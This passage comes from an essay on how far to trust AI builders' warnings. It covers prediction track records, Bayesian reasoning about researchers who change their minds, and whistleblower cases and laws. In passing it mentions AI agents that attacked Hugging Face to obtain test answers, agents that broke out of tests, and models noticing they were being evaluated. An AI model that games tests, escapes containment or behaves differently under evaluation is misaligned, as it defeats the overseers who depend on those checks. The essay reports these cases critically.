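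A researcher who suspects that the work is dangerous can likewise leave, or decide that the danger is small. But the experiment doesn't straightforwardly predict that AI companies' staff will deceive themselves, because the staff are more like the $20 group. They can admit the danger and stay for the money, or because they think a less careful company would take their place. Hubinger and Marks do admit the danger. The theory is also less secure than it used to be. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported on a related experiment that 39 laboratories had run with almost 4,900 people. Writing an essay against their own opinion shifted people's views, but whether they felt free to refuse made no difference, although the theory predicts that it should.

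Most researchers seem to accept that there is some risk, expect the benefits to be larger, and doubt, often correctly, that their own resignation would change anything. Motivated reasoning seems unlikely to be the main reason most of them stay quiet. If it were, those with the most to lose would presumably be the least worried, but Marks says that more senior people at AI companies are more worried. Researchers who had talked themselves out of the danger would also presumably put the risk near zero, but the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5 percent chance of something like extinction.

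Motives are a poor guide to who is right, because both sides have them. LeCun told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion". By June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for a company that depends on language models being a dead end, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). Bengio's institute has raised up to 300 million Canadian dollars because governments share his fears. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, goes further in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), saying that the young people who resign know they will get attention and feel virtuous, and that many of them aren't really engineers. That may be true of some, but Coxon trained models for three years, and Hinton and Bengio already had plenty of attention.

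Bias can also affect how people read new evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same two studies of the death penalty to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. One study found that executions deterred murder and the other found that they didn't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better research, and said afterwards that its opinion had grown stronger.

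Something like this happened in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result amazing but stressed how much human guidance it had needed, and denied that it meant general intelligence had arrived (Marcus, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, 2026). Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. He thought the same methods would work for anything a computer can test, including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Neither man changed his mind. Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but the next proof may need less of it.

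Predictions with dates are harder to reinterpret. According to the podcast description, LeCun expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different kind of AI. Hinton predicts his "Chernobyl" will happen by the end of that year.

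## How much weight should a builder's warning carry?

LeCun and Hinton have each made a prediction that anyone can check by the end of 2027. The dates of many older predictions by builders have already passed, and the accuracy of those predictions gives some idea of how far to trust the new ones.

A builder's warning is easier to weigh when we know what the builder really said. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources and found that some famous ones are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

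In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, and by 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. Good was still an optimist when he made these forecasts, and other optimists did no better. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

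Builders of every opinion have been bad at predicting dates, so it is fairer to score what they predicted separately from when they expected it. Below, a prediction marked "early" is one that came true, or is coming true, much later than the builder expected.

### Weizenbaum and Colby, 60 years on

Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In *This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI* (Korducki, 2025), the writer Brian Merchant adds that Weizenbaum saw how the owners of such programs could exploit people's wish for relationships.

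Many people have become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested at losing it that the company brought it back for paying customers. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment.

It is harder to show that the attachment does harm. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so the lonely ones may have talked to it more. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking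 to another person did.

There is also some evidence about delusions, from a study led by Mrinank Sharma that was much more precise than his vague resignation letter from Anthropic and came out a few weeks before it. His team used software to sort about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly. So Weizenbaum was right that ordinary people would confide in programs and credit them with understanding. But "delusional" fits only a small minority of users, and nobody knows how many of those were already ill.

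Kenneth Colby wanted to give such programs to patients, and the best evidence for his position came in 2025. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model they had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Participants rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

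The trial used Colby's comparison, between a program and almost no care, and on that he was right. Weizenbaum wanted to compare the program with a humane therapist, and nobody in the trial had one. He also feared that machine therapy would teach patients to see themselves as objects, which the trial did not measure. He would probably have taken the ratings of the patients' bond with the program as a sign that it had deceived them.

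Staff at Dartmouth read the messages and could step in, a safeguard that ordinary products lack. Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested several such products in 2025. They told one therapy chatbot that they had just lost their job, and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. It expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge, missing the possible suicide risk.

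Weizenbaum's example of a project to avoid was speech recognition. The University of St Andrews lecture notes *And finally …* list his fears that it would produce "listening machines for monitoring phones" and that it might cost too much even for a large hospital. He was right about the phones. In 2015, The Intercept described documents leaked by Edward Snowden that show the US National Security Agency was turning recorded calls into rough, searchable text. American prison phone companies do something similar with inmates' calls. But he was wrong about the cost, and many doctors now use speech recognition to write up their notes.

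### Hinton on radiologists and agents

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He called it "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Networks did become very good at parts of the job. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, so most needed only one radiologist to read them instead of two. The radiologists using it found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do. But hospitals still wanted radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015.

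One reason, according to Mousa, is that networks that do well on one hospital's scans often do worse on another's. Another is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. Faster reading can also create more work. If software halves the time it takes to read a scan and doctors then order twice as many scans, a hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Hinton knew a great deal about networks but had no special knowledge of hospitals.

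In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is fair, but it doesn't address his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed his advice, they would have had almost no new radiologists from about 2021 onwards, during a shortage.

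His warnings about agents have held up better. In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he was worried about people letting AI systems run code the systems had written themselves, which companies now do routinely. According to Constantin, he said in October 2026 that rogue agents communicating with one another had sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, and that it had now "all happened". The attack on Hugging Face supports him, but those agents were trying to get the answers to a test. His main fear is that AI will permanently take control from people, and whether that will happen is still an open question.

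Jensen Huang is clearly mistaken about this prediction when he says that all of Hinton's have been wrong. In the same podcast interview, he said that AI companies shouldn't ship systems they don't control, so he and Hinton may disagree less about today's agents than their quarrel suggests.

| Builder and prediction | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, probably before 2000 | None by 2000 | Wrong on the date |
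| Colby: therapy programs can help patients who get little care | Therabot did better than a waiting list in 2025 | Early |
| Weizenbaum: people will confide in programs and credit them with understanding | Many people do | Borne out |
| Weizenbaum: machine therapy makes patients see themselves as objects | The Therabot trial did not measure this | Still open |
| Weizenbaum: speech recognition will serve surveillance | Spies and prisons use it on phone calls | Borne out |
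| Weizenbaum: speech recognition may cost too much for a large hospital | It became cheap | Wrong |
| Hinton: networks will outdo radiologists within five to ten years | They match or beat them on some tasks | Early |
| Hinton: people should stop training radiologists | Hospitals needed more of them | Wrong |
| Hinton: AI agents may act in ways nobody intended | Several broke out of tests in 2026 | Borne out |
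| Hinton: AI may take control from people | It hasn't so far | Still open |

In the table, builders look better at foreseeing harm than at predicting when it will happen, but this may be because the predictions that came true are also the vaguest. Weizenbaum didn't say how many people would confide in programs, so almost any number would have counted in his favour. Hinton gave radiologists a deadline and advised people to act on it. Bar-Hillel's failed claim about translation suggests that builders are also bad at predicting what will never happen. Some warnings are hard to score even afterwards. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2, which could mean that the fear was wrong or that the delay worked.

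### Speaking against one's own interest

People tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose by speaking. American courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said, but the federal rules make an exception for some statements by people who can't testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

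Biologists use similar reasoning about animals. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that a signal can stay honest if only honest signallers gain more than they lose by sending it. For example, a readiness to fight shows strength because weak animals are more likely to get hurt.

The same logic applies to resignations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher who leaves an AI company gives up $1 million in shares. A researcher who fears a disaster values the chance to warn people at $1.5 million, while one who doesn't would gain only attention, which they value at $300,000. Only the frightened researcher leaves, so others can infer from the resignation what the researcher believes. Now suppose that fame and a new job are together worth $1.2 million to either researcher. Both leave, and others can no longer infer from a resignation which of them is afraid.

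It matters what the speaker gets in return for a warning. Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2026) points out that criminals who testify against their partners often hope for a shorter sentence, so testifying may serve their interests even though they admit to crimes of their own. It quotes an American appeals court that saw a "real peril" of invented testimony in every such deal.

Builders who warn can gain something from it. Ed Newton-Rex now runs an organisation that certifies the practice he resigned to defend, and Bengio's fears help LawZero raise money. Neither man seems to have changed his mind for the sake of his venture, since both founded their ventures afterwards. But once people depend on such a venture, they have a reason not to change their minds again. Hinton had less to gain than most, because he was retiring and had no company to fund, though he has received a great deal of attention.

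Warnings from companies need the most caution, because a company that calls its own model dangerous is also telling investors that the model is powerful. The warning is more credible when the company gives something up, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before the planned launch, than when a chief executive speaks of extinction and still launches on schedule.

Even a large sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how well people keep this in mind by having them read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued for giving the courts either more power or less. The criminal persuaded nobody when he asked for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he asked for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8* still gives this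 as an example of how to earn trust. Readers had good reason to think the criminal meant what he said, but he could still have been wrong about what stronger courts would achieve.

Trust can also make people careless. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier study in which the quality of a speaker's arguments mattered less to listeners when he argued against his own interest. This was mainly true of people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who seem to have assumed that such a speaker must be right.

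Petty and colleagues then asked whether it matters if a speaker argues against his group's interest instead of his own. They showed 66 white students the opening of a letter about a scholarship, supposedly by a Black student named Bill Johnston whose parents had not attended the university. Depending on the version, he argued that the money should go to himself, another finalist, minority students, or the children of former students. Readers trusted him more when he gave up his own chance. Arguing against his group surprised them but did not make them trust him more, perhaps because he also seemed disloyal. In a second experiment, arguing against the group made readers examine the arguments more closely.

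A builder who resigns in public usually gives something up and criticises colleagues. Coxon gave up shares and criticised his colleagues, so it isn't surprising that some people found him brave and others questioned his motives. If the student experiments are a guide, readers who mainly notice the shares he gave up may not check his arguments carefully enough.

### What one reversal is worth

Bayes' rule, which Bengio wants his Scientist AI to use, can show roughly how much one builder's reversal should change a reader's beliefs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

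Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is gravely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 3 percent of builders turn against their work if the danger is real, and 1 percent do if it isn't. The reader picks one builder in advance, follows her career and sees her turn.

She is three times as likely to turn against her work if the danger is real as if it isn't, so the rule is to multiply the odds of danger by 3, which raises them from 1/4 to 3/4. The reader's estimate of the danger should therefore rise from 20 percent to 43 percent, which is a big change for one person's opinion to cause.

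But people hear only about the builders who turn, not about one they picked in advance. Suppose there are 100 builders, each with a 3 percent chance of turning if the danger is real and a 1 percent chance if it isn't, and the news reports a reversal whenever there is at least one. The chance of such a report is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95 percent, if the danger is real, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, if it isn't. The report is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so a reader who thought the danger had a 20 percent chance of being real should raise that to 27 percent. With 1,000 builders, at least one is almost certain to turn in either case, so the report is almost no evidence of danger.

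Builders who stay silent are also evidence. If the reader learns that exactly one of the 100 builders turned against their work, the danger becomes less likely, because three would typically turn if the danger were real and one if it weren't.

Reversals can also spread from one builder to another. Two independent reversals would multiply the odds that the danger is real by 9. But suppose the second builder is a friend of the first and has an even chance of simply following her, whether or not the danger is real. Otherwise he makes up his own mind. Once she has reversed, the probability that he does too is 51.5 percent if the danger is real and 50.5 percent if it isn't, so his reversal adds almost nothing to the evidence from hers.

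| What the reader learns | Odds multiply by | New chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| A builder picked in advance turned | 3 | 43% |
| At least one of 100 turned | 1.5 | 27% |
| At least one of 1,000 turned | 1.0 | 20% |
| Exactly one of 100 turned | 0.4 | 9% |
| Two picked in advance turned independently | 9 | 69% |
| Two turned, and the second probably followed the first | 3.1 | 43% |

A builder who stays silent may still be worried, as Weizenbaum found when colleagues thanked him in private. If many others have turned against their work without telling anyone, the 9 percent is too low. Surveys of AI researchers avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who would never write an open letter, though worried researchers may be more willing to answer.

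The weakest number in the example is the "three times", which nobody has measured. Builders turn against their work for reasons that have little to do with whether AI is dangerous, such as a war or reaching an age when they want to retire. The more common such reasons are, the closer the ratio gets to 1. Someone who thinks fear of AI is mostly fashion will set the ratio near 1 and ignore every reversal, and the arithmetic can't show that they are wrong.

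Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all spoke out within a few months in 2023. They gave different reasons, which suggests that they didn't simply copy one another. But all three were reacting to the same few language models, so their reversals are better described as three expert interpretations of the same evidence than as independent evidence. Their interpretations still carry some weight, particularly Hofstadter's, since he had expected neural networks to fail.

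### What insiders know and what they guess

Insiders deserve the most weight on things they have seen and outsiders haven't. Jan Leike knew whether his team had received its computing power. Suchir Balaji knew how OpenAI gathered text, and Coxon knew how often models noticed that they were being tested. Inventing such a claim is risky because colleagues can contradict it. Joe Benton could have contradicted Coxon's account but called it broadly accurate.

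Someone who has used an unreleased model is probably a better guide than an outsider to what AI will do in six months, but this advantage shrinks quickly for predictions further ahead. When Coxon said that people could lose effective control of events by the end of 2027, he was combining what he had seen with guesses about rival companies, governments and future discoveries, to which his job gave him no special access.

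Readers can easily miss when a speaker moves from claims based on their own work to claims that aren't, because the speaker sounds equally confident about both. For example, Hinton's view that neural networks would learn to read scans came from his own work, but his view about how many radiologists hospitals would need did not.

Working inside a company can also mislead people. Staff at one laboratory hear the same arguments every day and mostly see the models that someone found impressive enough to show around. An insider's report that "everyone here is frightened" may be accurate and still deserve about as much weight as one frightened person's opinion, because the staff didn't form their views independently.

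### Checking the argument instead

Often a reader can check the builder's argument directly. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2007 post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. If both give the same full argument and the listener can follow every step, it matters much less who is speaking, because the geologist's fame was useful only as a sign that he probably had good reasons.

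Hinton's argument about digital copies can be judged without relying on his authority. Anyone who understands averaging can see that two identical networks can pool what they have learned, while two brains can't. This would be true even if Hinton had never doubted his work or later took back his warning. Wiener's argument about badly chosen purposes can be judged the same way, and the boat in CoastRunners is now better evidence for it than Wiener's reputation.

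Readers can't check Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, so they can only decide how far to trust his judgement. Most warnings combine an argument that readers can check with a judgement that they have to trust. A reader might accept that control is useful for almost any goal, but still need to rely on somebody's judgement about whether real agents will seek it. The builder's record and motives matter for the parts that the reader can't check.

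Checking a builder's arguments is also difficult. Yudkowsky admitted that authority always counts for something, because an expert may have noticed problems that a listener wouldn't. A clever speaker can also present only the arguments that favour one side, and each might hold up when checked.

People pay more attention to arguments when they have a reason to. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference. This is mildly encouraging, although six arguments are not necessarily better than two.

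A newer experiment, *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019), directly tested the words of a real convert, the British environmentalist Mark Lynas. He had helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops, then announced in a 2013 speech to farmers that he now supported the crops. In 2017 the researchers showed 727 American adults one of three cuts of the speech. In one, Lynas only listed the benefits of the crops, such as using less insecticide. In another, he set each benefit against what he used to believe. In the longest, he also explained that he had changed his mind after noticing that he accepted the science on climate change but not on crops.

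The researchers expected the convert to seem more trustworthy, but all three groups rated his credibility about the same. People who saw either conversion version did rate his arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale, and people who found the arguments stronger were more favourable to the crops. Explaining the change of mind in detail made no further difference.

The conversion versions had a small total effect on opinions in the researchers' model, moving attitudes by roughly 0.1 on a scale where a typical person was 0.75 from the average. The explanation is also less certain than the paper's subtitle, "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals", suggests. Participants reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments, so some may have praised the arguments because they already liked the crops. And 54 percent of the people who saw the plain version thought Lynas had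 changed his mind, although that version did not say so. This would hide part of any difference in trust between the versions.

Another gap in the design is that both conversion versions raised objections to the crops and answered them, while the plain version didn't. Earlier research had found that answering objections makes a message more persuasive whoever delivers it. A fourth version, in which someone who had always liked the crops answered the same objections, would have shown whether the conversion itself mattered.

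University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* describes a later experiment in which stories by people who had at first resisted the vaccine improved unvaccinated adults' attitudes to it. In both studies the converts moved from fear to acceptance. Hinton and Coxon moved in the opposite direction, and Lyons and colleagues warn that a story about turning against something may work differently. They add that people could also use conversion stories to weaken public understanding of science.

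Lynas made the same claims about insecticide and farmers, with the same evidence, in all three edited versions. People still found his arguments stronger when he said he used to believe the opposite.

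## What happens to insiders who warn, and what protects them?

People inside AI companies who change their minds about their work have to worry about being fired, and about contracts that limit what they may disclose. Mark Lynas, who changed his mind about genetically modified crops, worked for himself and had no employer who could fire him for it.

### What an employee can lose

Weizenbaum lost friends over his dissent but kept his job because he had tenure. An American company can generally dismiss an employee for any reason or none, unless a law forbids the reason.

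Employees who are paid partly in shares can lose money by leaving. Suppose an engineer is due $2 million of shares over four years and leaves after three. She keeps the $1.5 million she has earned, called vested shares, and gives up the remaining $500,000. Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic. Until 2024, someone who left OpenAI and criticized it could lose vested shares too.

Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also have to leave the United States. Many work on an H-1B visa, which requires an employer to sponsor them. After losing a job, they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. An accusation of leaking from their last employer can make it harder to find a sponsor in that time.

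Confidentiality terms also outlast the job. An insider's best evidence is usually test logs, code and internal messages, which belong to the company, whereas a professor can publish the data behind a warning. A 2016 federal law protects people who pass trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider worried about something that isn't illegal has to describe it vaguely or risk a lawsuit.

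### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues on the risks of large language models. They discussed the energy used in training and the prejudices in text collections too big for anyone to check. They also warned that readers mistake fluent text for understanding, which was Weizenbaum's complaint about ELIZA.

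In November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied that she would remove her name if the company told her who had reviewed the paper and what they said, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal mailing list, criticising Google's treatment of women and minorities and telling colleagues to stop wasting effort on its diversity paperwork. On 2 December a manager wrote that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately because of her email to the list.

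Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said she had set conditions the company could not meet and that Google respected her decision to leave. He also said the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers with a day's notice.

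Gebru and Google agree on most of the events. She had given Google an ultimatum, but offering to leave later, on conditions, is not the same as resigning immediately, so her word, "fired", seems to me the more accurate one. Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant research, but the usual remedy is a revision. The paper came out at a conference in March 2021.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

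### OpenAI's exit agreements

Gebru could at least say in public what she thought of Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle very powerful AI responsibly. The papers he received on leaving contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the promise existed. He refused, risking vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

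Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements in Vox that May, days after Jan Leike resigned. Company documents allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested equity of people who did not sign. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could sell their equity. Because the company was private, anyone excluded might never be able to turn their equity into money, however much it was worth.

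Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published corporate documents from 2023, with Altman's signature, that gave the company the power to do so. He may not have read them closely. Even if the company never carries out a threat like this, it still silences people because they don't test it.

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage, because the law gave him little protection. In July 2024 other insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to federal regulators. Anthropic said the same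 month that some of its severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company, and that it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

After OpenAI dropped a ban on criticism, Kokotajlo could say that the company was reckless, but its confidentiality rules still barred him from publishing an internal document to prove it.

### The "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 he and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and all those still at the company stayed anonymous. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. VentureBeat quotes the dangers they listed, from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed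 the letter.

They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They should set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
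4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the letter in effect lets the employee judge when the other processes have failed. The signatories tried to narrow it by accepting that people should not release confidential material unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists.

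OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called the company reckless but gave few details. That was true, and it made the letter easier to ignore. But the signatories were complaining about roughly this problem, that insiders may break their contracts by producing evidence and sound as if they have nothing to report without it.

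Pressure can also be less formal than a contract. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on staff who wanted to publish research about risks, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was suitable to publish. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, said the company told him it was for a leak. He said he had shared a safety-planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had held against him his memo to the board, which warned that its secrets were poorly protected from foreign spies. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his concerns.

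### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

A similar but larger argument began in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack on Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for that outside investigation, and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Jasmine Wang, who managed programmes on the safety team, coined the word "pacing", which the employees' July letter had used for a controlled slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

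OpenAI dismissed all three around the end of September. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to the company's safety leaders, and each described online the reason they had heard. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports all three accounts. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni gave a similar account, and NPR quotes him as saying that he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had needed the inbox for recruiting, and said she later asked IT to remove her access, which it did not do.

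OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but gave no details. The three also denied telling the news site The Information about weaknesses in the monitoring of the Astra model, which the site reported on 1 September.

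Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has released. Most companies would dismiss someone for reading an executive's email without a reason, and the public accounts don't establish whether Wang opened the inbox after she stopped needing it. An employer may also have good reasons, including privacy, for not publishing a disciplinary file. But Korbak says he never received the details himself, and he would need them to rebut the accusation.

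The three wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" OpenAI had prized. The dismissals could have that effect even if the company had good grounds for them. A colleague who has to speak to METR next month knows that two people lost their jobs after doing so, but not what they did wrong, so it is safer to tell METR less. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. A published rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would have reassured them more.

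The dispute matters for the quality of outside checks because METR depends on staff to explain what the records mean. Senator Blumenthal's office had already complained in a September letter to OpenAI (2026) that the company reportedly set the terms of the audit and released data on only one week of the operation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Its report with Redwood had still revealed a good deal about the scale of the attack, though it describes the investigation as brief.

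Sayidali and colleagues describe another case, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

### Reporting something that is legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. An accountant who finds faked figures can cite the law against faking them. But in most places, no law forbids a company from training a model that its own engineers think they may be unable to control.

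The United States has no single whistleblower statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Employees of private companies are usually protected only when they report particular offences, such as fraud against investors. Most states also protect only reports of illegality, and New York is the exception.

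California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for AI companies, but its whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that train the largest models. It protects them when they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or covered colleagues with power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists or outside evaluators.

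Within those limits, SB 53 is fairly strong. Companies can't use a contract to block such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people the law protects.

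The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, who may report directly to the authorities, including through a confidential tool run by the EU's AI Office. They may also go public if the authorities have not acted within three months (six in some cases), or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The report must concern a breach, which can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most powerful models, so a danger can itself be a breach. But the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the protection may not cover the stage that most worries an insider.

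The broadest U.S. proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced with five senators from both parties in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, whether or not the danger is illegal. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the Justice Department or a member of Congress. The bill would also cover reports of weak security that might let somebody steal an advanced model, which was Aschenbrenner's complaint. Whistleblowers who won a case would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force them into private arbitration first.

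The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, although 22 groups had written in support of it. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both versions cover contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for adding them. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), so the protections were still a proposal.

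A different federal law could leave insiders with less protection than they have now. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups opposed any measure that would override state AI laws. If Congress overrode those laws without passing protections of its own, insiders would probably lose the ones in SB 53.

### An engineer and a training run

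Suppose an engineer in San Francisco keeps the computers running for a large AI company that is about to train agents with live internet access. The company's published safety plan allows this and no law forbids it, but she thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the agents will break into other organisations' systems.

| Rule | Does her job qualify? | Does her worry qualify? | Whom could she tell? |
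|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, as she doesn't work on safety risks | Only if the harm could be catastrophic | Managers, responsible colleagues, state or federal authorities |
| New York's labour law, if she worked there | Yes | If it is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies |
| EU directive, if she worked there | Yes | If the run would breach the AI Act | The company, authorities, and sometimes the public |
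| Federal bill, if Congress passed it | Yes | If the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators and Congress |

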